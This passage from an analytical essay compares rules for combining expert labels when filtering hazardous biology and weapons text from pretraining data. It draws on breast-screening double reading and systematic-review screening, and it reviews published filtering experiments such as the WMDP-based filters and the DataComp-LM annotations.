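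The number of missed studies also understates their effect. Researchers recalculated the review's results for seven of the screenings. In three of these, all done by the less experienced reviewer, omitting the missed studies would have changed the findings substantially.

Two reviewers can combine their screening decisions in two ways. Under the rule that Shemilt and colleagues (2016) call "safety first" in *Use of cost-effectiveness analysis to compare the efficiency of study identification methods*, an abstract goes forward if either reviewer includes it. In conventional double screening, the reviewers must settle their disagreements before anyone fetches the full text. Safety first avoids these discussions but adds full-text reading. Suppose 100 of 10,000 abstracts are relevant, and each reviewer independently includes 87% of those and 5% of the others. One reviewer would send 582 papers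 to full-text reading, 87 of them relevant. Safety first would send about 1,064, 98 of them relevant, so the team would read about 482 more papers to find 11 more relevant studies.

A second reviewer also makes the initial screening take about two and a half times as long. *Paper 2*, a guide to rapid reviews, recommends that a second person check only what the first excluded, which has the same effect as safety first with slightly less reading. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* goes further and drops the second reviewer when an abstract fails for several reasons or on an objective criterion. That approach kept 98% to 100% of the relevant studies. Similarly, one reader could rule out the recipes and football reports in a hazard sample, leaving the panel's time for biology and chemistry.

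### What adjudicators add and how they fail

A blind adjudicator who is no more skilled than the first readers only adds a third vote. Real adjudicators have more information. Arbitrators in the Scottish breast-screening service see the earlier readers' assessments, and the retina specialists could re-examine a photograph in light of a colleague's objection. Time also matters. The specialists thought they had graded more precisely during adjudication than doctors usually do in everyday practice.

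Seeing another reader's decision can also make readers defer to it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1.1 million women to compare English centres where the second reader could see the first reader's decision with centres where it was hidden. When the first reader had flagged a woman attending for the first time, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader had not flagged her, visibility made no difference, so second readers seem to have deferred only to decisions to flag.

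When only disagreements go to arbitration, a second reader who copies the first reader's flag can let a false alarm through without review. Of the women called back, 20.6% had cancer at centres where the second reader could see the first reader's decision, and 22.1% at centres where it was hidden. The difference may partly reflect the centres themselves, because first readers flagged fewer women at centres that hid their decisions, even though they had no earlier decision to copy at either kind of centre. Under an either-reader rule, copying a flag would not change the outcome, since one flag is already enough.

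Seniority seems to strengthen the effect. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers in a Scottish service with 11 readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves. Pairs who agreed more did not find fewer cancers, but the study did not count cancers that emerged between screenings, so it could not show whether deference led to more misses. A hazard-labelling team can reduce the risk of deference with little extra work by collecting the first flags independently and hiding names from the adjudicator. The adjudicator can also record a judgement before reading anyone's reasons.

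Discussion can also introduce bias. People who talk to others with similar views can end up with a more extreme version of what they already thought, which psychologists call group polarisation. This effect did not dominate in the retinal study, because it would have entrenched the majority's grades, whereas discussion changed 113 of them, 97 towards more severe disease and 16 towards less. The specialists may have overlooked many real lesions at first, but it may also be easier to persuade colleagues that a faint mark is there than that it isn't. The study had no outside check that could distinguish between these explanations. Discussion could likewise push panels that review dual-use research towards more severe ratings, because a vivid account of how someone might misuse a protocol is more memorable than the reasons the misuse would probably fail.

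A lone adjudicator also imposes one person's standard on every contested case, and those cases can include many of the positives. In Norway, readers disagreed about only 7% of women, but those women had 23% of the cancers found at screening. In hazard labelling, suppose the adjudicator thinks routine virology methods are never worth removing. Then the virology paper with two flags out of five gets a 0, and so does every similar paper. Random mistakes by many readers would partly average out during training, but the classifier will learn the adjudicator's consistent bias as if it were a fact about virology.

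Duijm and colleagues' panel guarded against this by referring a woman if any one of its three members wanted to. Rotating the adjudicators and giving some documents to two of them without telling either would at least show how much the labels depend on who decides.

### Misses that cause no disagreement

Neither adjudicating disagreements nor the any-flag rule can catch a hazard that every reader misses. In Norway, both readers had cleared 735 of 911 women with interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a negative result or a false alarm.

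Not all of those were mistakes, because some tumours grow quickly and others don't show on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in 31%. If the same share applied to the 735 Norwegian women, about 230 would have had signs that both readers missed, more than twice the 97 interval cancers among women whom one reader flagged but consensus dismissed. Hindsight probably inflates the 31%, but misses by both readers could still be a larger problem than dismissals at consensus.

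Many studies have no way to detect cases that every reader missed. The retina specialists revisited only the photographs on which they disagreed, so any disease that all three missed counts as healthy in the reference labels. Most of Waffenschmidt and colleagues' evaluations defined the relevant studies as those that a pair of reviewers had found, so a study that both reviewers missed does not count as missed.

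Checking unflagged documents at random finds few missed hazards when hazards are rare. In the earlier example with two readers, the 40 hazards that both miss are among about 89,400 unflagged documents. If an expert rereads a random 1,000 of those, the sample has only about a 36% chance of including any of the 40.

An additional reader is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the existing readers. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* describes a service that added an AI system after the usual two human readers. Across nearly 29,000 cases, people reviewed the additional cases it flagged, called back 70 more women and found 24 more cancers, an increase of 7%. About a third of the additional women called back had cancer, a much higher rate than in the Dutch or Norwegian programmes.

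Readers who make different mistakes also disagree more often. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) simulated replacing the second reader with Google's AI system for 115,973 women at five British services. Cancer detection rose by 18% to 20%, depending on the service's arbitration rule, and total reading time fell by about a third, but the number of arbitration readings rose by 60%. Real arbitrators might have dismissed some of the additional cancers. For hazard labels, a language model could serve as the extra reader, and an adjudicator could review the documents that it flagged but the experts cleared.

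### Where the comparison with hazard labels fails

No test can confirm that a document is hazardous the way a biopsy can confirm a cancer. Researchers can test whether a text helps someone complete a dangerous task, as Saebo and colleagues did with AI agents and software flaws, but doing so for a pandemic virus would itself be dangerous. A hazard adjudicator's decision is therefore usually final, even when it is wrong.

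Radiologists also get feedback. Readers in England must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and they can find out which of the women they flagged had cancer. An expert who flags a virology paper will almost never learn whether it would have helped an attacker. Radiologists' ability to pick out the more dangerous mammograms by consensus may depend on their practice and feedback, so hazard adjudicators could be considerably worse at sorting contested documents.

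Medical and literature screening differ most from any-flag training labels in what happens after a flag. Dutch readers called back 3,540 women, and further tests showed that 2,842 of them did not have cancer. Safety-first screening has a similar second stage, in which someone reads the full paper. In both fields, the either-reader rule decides who or what gets a closer look. An any-flag training label has no such stage, so it teaches the classifier to treat a lone flag as a confirmed hazard, and a document that the filter removes usually isn't examined again. The closest equivalent to the Dutch rule would be to send every document with at least one flag to an adjudicator.

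Screening also offers another chance to catch a missed cancer. Women in Norway return every two years, and the next round found 243 cancers in women who had been flagged by only one reader and dismissed at consensus. A developer who misses a hazardous document cannot remove it from the training data after the model has been trained.

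## Filters built for pretraining data

Breast-screening records include both readers' opinions, so researchers can work out what a different rule for combining them would have missed. Published filters for pretraining data come with almost no comparable records. Their builders usually had one label per document, taken from the document's source or from a language model, so there was no disagreement to record. Only Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, collected several votes on each document, and they wanted to remove low-quality web pages, not hazards.

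| Project | Text to remove | Where the labels came from | Labels per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | Source papers of a benchmark; a language model for web pages | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Weapons information | Examples based on a written policy; machine-written documents for testing | No votes reported |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine, as a harmless stand-in | A language model for documents; an automatic procedure for single tokens | 1 |
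| Li and colleagues | Low-quality web pages | Chosen sources for training; people for a check on 499 documents | 1 in training, 3 in the check |

### Hazard labels borrowed from a benchmark

O'Brien and colleagues call their hazardous examples expert-labelled. The examples come from WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark), a multiple-choice test that subject experts wrote to measure knowledge related to weapons but harmless in itself. The test's makers share the 24,453 biology papers they used as sources for its questions, and O'Brien's team counted those papers as hazardous. A paper can be a good source for a question without being dangerous, and nobody gave a second opinion on any of the papers. The invented virology paper would get a 1 if a question writer had used it, regardless of how five experts would have voted.

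WMDP's harmless examples are 66,360 general biology papers, excluding the source papers and any paper containing keywords from the test's topics. A harmless paper about a dangerous virus would therefore rarely be included, which has much the same effect as discarding contested documents.

O'Brien's team also wanted training data that looked more like the web. They had one language model rewrite each hazardous paper as a lecture, an exam and an article, so any wrong label on a paper appeared four times in the training data. They adjusted a larger model's instructions until it did well on held-out examples, then had it label about 75,000 web documents that contained terms from their blocklist. These labels partly fill the gap, since many of the documents mention a blocked term harmlessly, but each document was labelled only once, by one model.

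The model called 8,538 of 74,865 web documents hazardous, or 11%. The blocklist matched 8.42% of the pretraining corpus, so if the sample was typical of those matches, the base rate was roughly 1% by this model's standard, the same as in the earlier calculations. When the team removed only documents that the classifier scored above 0.5, they lost 0.94% of the corpus. This is consistent with the estimate, although the classifier was trained partly on the same labels.

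### What over-filtering bought

The team's "strong" filter is the blocklist alone. The 98% recall and 44% to 58% precision given in the first section both overstate its performance. The blocklist's terms came from WMDP's source papers, so a test on more source papers can't reveal hazards that the benchmark's writers overlooked. More than a third of the combined test set was hazardous, but only 11% of the web documents that matched the blocklist were. At that rate, the filter removed around 30 million harmless documents from the pretraining corpus along with 4 million hazardous ones.

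The classifier then scores the documents that match the blocklist. It takes up to 8,192 tokens at a time, so the team split longer documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above 0.0105. This is the any-flag rule applied to chunks instead of experts, and it becomes stricter as documents get longer, just as the original rule becomes stricter with more experts. If each chunk of a harmless ten-chunk book independently had a 2% chance of scoring above the threshold, the book would have an 18% chance of removal. Most documents probably fit in one chunk, though, since the corpus averages about 1,200 tokens per document.

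O'Brien's team chose a threshold, 0.0105, that removed about 5% of the annealing data, the 50 billion tokens, rich in science and instructions, that their models were trained on last. They did not derive it by weighing the harm of misses against the harm of false alarms. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed only 2.02% of those documents. About 2.6 million documents scored between the two thresholds. The team trained a model on data filtered at 0.5 but left it out of their main tests, so it is unclear what removing those 2.6 million documents achieved.

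The main comparison is between models with 6.9 billion parameters. Both filters used the blocklist alone for the first 500 billion tokens. In the annealing phase, the strong filter again used only the blocklist, while the "weak" filter added the classifier. The table gives scores for hazardous biology and for general knowledge. Guessing would score 25% on the first three tests.

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
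|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing documents removed | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a test of 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Both filters removed much of the hazardous knowledge. With the options hidden, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing. But removing nearly twice as many annealing documents brought no measurable extra safety. The two filters differ by 1.4 points on one WMDP test and by 2.3 points in the opposite direction on the second. The tests have only about 900 and 1,100 questions, so gaps of around four points could arise by chance. A third model, filtered with the classifier in both phases, scored about the same (35.3% and 25.7%). The clearest sign of a downside is the strong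 filter's 1.7-point drop on MMLU, although some MMLU questions are about virology, so part of that loss may be intended.

The effect on ordinary biology is harder to judge. O'Brien's team tested their models on high-school and college biology, and a team member later wrote that filtering had not notably lowered MMLU biology scores. For the weak filter, they replaced the removed annealing documents with others that had matched the blocklist but passed the classifier. This kept the amount of science about the same, which probably helped. However, they excluded virology and medical genetics from their measure of harmless biology because those subjects overlap with WMDP, so any loss in ordinary virology would not show up in this measure.

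Many of the removed documents appear to have been harmless. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filters' accuracy on the real corpus, which would have required labelling a large sample, but they printed twelve randomly chosen documents that the weak filter had removed. These include a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a news story about oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. None of the twelve looks dangerous to a lay reader, and O'Brien and colleagues say that the false-positive rates are probably high.

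Many of the removed papers may also have been too short to judge properly. The academic papers in the annealing data averaged about 370 tokens, roughly the length of an abstract. An expert who flags a virology paper because of one line in its methods section would find nothing to flag in its abstract, and a filter that removes the abstract is removing it because of the paper's subject.

Although the filtering was imprecise, it was hard to undo. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of hazardous-topic text, over ten times as much as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. An attacker with the right documents could presumably go further, but the result shows why developers accept crude labels.

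### Two detectors at once

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they generated some. A language model answered harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of the model without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP. Each answer's label depended only on which test the question came from. This method produces hardly any borderline cases, so nobody had to decide how to label them.

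A large language model with written instructions about what to flag did best on these documents, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller classifier, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team built filters around the small one and tried two ways of adding a second detector.

The team first added a list of names associated with weapons for "parallel flagging", which presumably means that either the list or the classifier could get a document removed, as under the any-flag rule. The list did not consistently improve the trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and preserving harmless science. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier was already catching most of the documents that contained those names. If so, the list acted like a second expert who shares the first one's opinions, which adds little under any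 rule for combining labels.

The second addition was a "2-step" filter, in which the large model presumably re-examined what the small classifier had flagged. The filter would then remove a document only if both models flagged it, which is a unanimity rule. Such a filter misses any hazard that either model misses. It performed worse than the small classifier alone. Models trained on the data it filtered did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data, though this difference is more likely to be noise than a real effect.

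The detector with the best score on the synthetic documents made the worst filter on real ones, which is a reason to be wary of testing filters on easy examples. Chen and colleagues think that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that the definition of harm may be too subtle to put into instructions. The experiment doesn't show that unanimity is a bad rule for experts, because the second detector may have been poor at judging real documents.

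The team plotted hazardous against harmless ability for the small classifier alone, at a range of thresholds. Each point is a model trained on data filtered at one threshold, and both measures are relative to a model trained without filtering. Stricter filtering reduced weapons knowledge further, but eventually began to reduce chemistry and biology knowledge too. The team chose a threshold of 0.939, where accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, this removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. None of the harmless abilities fell significantly, including chemistry and biology. The team seems to have picked this threshold after seeing the whole curve, so a fresh test might show a slightly worse trade-off.

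Chen and colleagues also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched what the filter was meant to remove. This is reassuring about false positives, but they would have had to read unflagged documents to find what the filter missed.

O'Brien's team took its hazardous labels from WMDP, and Chen's team used WMDP's questions to write its test documents. Both teams also used the questions to measure the finished model's knowledge. If WMDP's writers overlooked a kind of hazard, or left it out because they could not agree on it, neither team would have noticed that its hazard filter missed it.

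### How narrow a filter can be

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, was less hopeful about filtering in a post on X. Wei wrote that removing only information directly related to chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do in those areas, and that broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought making it work would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful for science. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models learn to look things up. Anthropic chose to rely on classifiers that monitor conversations instead.

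The post gives no figures and doesn't explain how the company labelled the data or whether it replaced what it removed, so it is hard to weigh against the published experiments. It may conflict less with O'Brien and colleagues' results than it seems to. By the estimate above, nearly nine in ten of the pretraining documents their filters removed were harmless, so much of the filters' effect may have come from losing ordinary virology and immunology. Their results also support Wei's point about looking things up, because the filtered models did well on questions about hazardous topics when the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

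If narrow filters do little, this affects the choice of labelling rule. Careful adjudication produces precise labels, but a filter trained on them leaves the neighbouring science in the corpus, and a capable model might work out much of the missing knowledge from it. The any-flag rule gives a broader filter, but the extra documents it removes are those a cautious expert happened to flag, which may not be the ones a model would learn most from.

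In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, links the decision to fears that increasingly autonomous AI could make cyberattacks much worse.

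However, the removed material probably came from the model's later training data, not its pretraining data. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as its predecessor and different mainly in its later training. The base model had therefore probably already learned from whatever its corpus contained.

### Errors added on purpose

Rathi and Radford tested how much labelling errors matter, using medicine as the knowledge to remove and biology as the related field to keep. Most of their experiments filter individual tokens. They labelled these with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and had another language model pick out the roughly 600 features that concerned medicine. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly to it, or if it was next to a medical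 token and at least one responded weakly.

This is in effect a two-flag rule, with features in place of experts. Rathi and Radford required more than one feature because some features respond to health or biochemistry in general, and because the descriptions used to sort the features vary in quality. A labelling team might require two flags for similar reasons. But Rathi and Radford chose these settings mostly by looking at the results, and did not report how requiring one flag or three would have changed the filter.

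Their test with randomly flipped decisions, mentioned in the first section, started from a classifier with an error rate of 11%. If a fraction r of the decisions flip, the error rate becomes

0.89r + 0.11(1 − r)

so flipping 5% of decisions raises it to 14.9%. They measured the effect by asking how much compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to reach the same skill with medical text. The first few points of added error did the most damage, and the effect then levelled off. This makes sense if a model learns a great deal from the first medical text that slips through and less from each further piece.

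Rathi and Radford's experiment suggests that misses are harmful, but it doesn't measure the effect of noisy expert labels, because they flipped the classifier's final decisions rather than the labels it learns from. Random errors in those labels would partly average out during training, so the same error rate there should do less harm. Labelling rules also make systematic errors. Random flips let through a little of every medical topic, whereas majority vote could let through nearly everything on a topic that only one specialist recognises as hazardous. A filter trained on majority-vote labels could therefore have a low error rate and still let the model learn a lot about that topic.

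Rathi and Radford propose compensating for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold, which is the aggressive filtering described in the first section. They conclude that even bad classifiers can make effective filters this way if the models are large enough, but they tested this with their best classifier. A bad one may give some hazards very low scores, and a threshold low enough to catch those would also remove a great deal of other material.

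In the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out medical tokens slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no effect on other sciences or the humanities. To compare token and document filtering, the researchers trained smaller models on data with between 3% and 50% of tokens removed. For the same loss of medical skill, removing whole documents consistently reduced biology performance more. A document filter has to discard a long biology paper to remove one medical paragraph.

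Document filters also removed less of the target knowledge than token filters did. After document filtering, the largest models handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. The equivalent was less than one seven-thousandth of the compute after token filtering. This suggests another way to handle the virology paper. If the experts who flagged it can mark the passage that worries them, a developer could remove only that passage. Experts may not need to mark every line, because token classifiers trained on document or sentence labels worked only slightly less well than those trained on token labels.

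As the first section described, a large classifier trained on a small one's weak labels beat the small one on single tokens but not on whole documents. One likely reason is that the full training set had 8.2 million labelled tokens but only 128,000 documents, so a document classifier has far fewer chances to average out a mistake. Another is that a weak classifier probably makes the same mistake on similar documents, and a more powerful one can learn that mistake as a rule. A hazard filter could learn mistakes in the same way if the experts who label its training data share them.

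### Votes on quality

The DataComp-LM project tried to find which web pages make the best training data. Its most successful filter, like O'Brien's, learned from examples labeled by their source. The good examples came from a collection of instructions and answers and from popular posts on a forum for simple explanations, and the rest were randomly sampled web pages. The researchers also wanted to know whether people could choose pages better than the filter did.

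Li and colleagues asked 16 AI students and professors to judge whether random documents would be useful for training a language model. Three people judged each of 499 documents, and their judgments differed on 218 (44%), even though the annotators had written instructions and examples. The instructions called the task subjective and asked annotators to consider several things at once, including whether a document would help with specific tests and whether it contained anything harmful.

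The team then made two sets of reference labels, one by majority vote on all 499 documents and the other from only the 281 on which everyone agreed. They used both sets to test their quality filters, not to train them. If people were good judges, filters that agreed with them more closely should have selected data that produced better language models.

On most tests, the researchers found no relationship between a filter's agreement with people and the quality of the resulting model. One filter, which asked a language model whether each page was helpful, had an AUC of about 82% against the majority labels, meaning that it usually ranked pages the way people did. Filters based on simple word patterns had an AUC of about 73%, whether they were the best or the worst of their kind at selecting data. Yet models trained on the first filter's choices scored about 28.5 on a set of general tests,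 where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100, while several of the word-based filters led to scores above 31. Agreement with the unanimous labels did not predict model quality any better.

Hazard experts have an easier task in that a virologist who is asked whether a protocol would work doesn't have to predict how a language model will learn from it. But a hazard filter is also meant to change what a model can do, and the documents that look dangerous are not necessarily the ones that add most to its abilities. Rathi and Radford acknowledge the same problem with their labels, which mark text as medical without measuring how much it contributes to medical skill. A rule that matches expert opinion perfectly could therefore still select the wrong documents.

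### The missing comparison

None of these teams trained the same classifier on the same expert-labelled hazard documents under different rules for combining labels, so their work provides no direct evidence on which of majority vote, the any-flag rule, adjudication or soft labels would catch more hazards or discard less ordinary science. Chen and colleagues came closest, but they combined detectors rather than expert labels.

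Training O'Brien and colleagues' classifier took about one five-thousandth of the compute they needed for a single language model, so compute is not the main obstacle to training one classifier per rule. With a trustworthy set of test labels, a team could compare the classifiers' recall and false-positive rates without training a language model.

Collecting expert votes is the expensive part. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and the papers still have only one label each. With a panel, several experts would have to read each paper, and the test labels would have to come from a source other than the panel's votes.

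Training a language model on each version of the filtered data would be a more convincing test, but the differences might be too small to detect. On a thousand multiple-choice questions, two models' scores would have to differ by about four points before chance became an unlikely explanation, though comparing their answers question by question could detect a smaller difference. The models trained with the strong and weak filters scored within about four points of each other on hazardous biology, even though the filters differed by nearly four million annealing documents.
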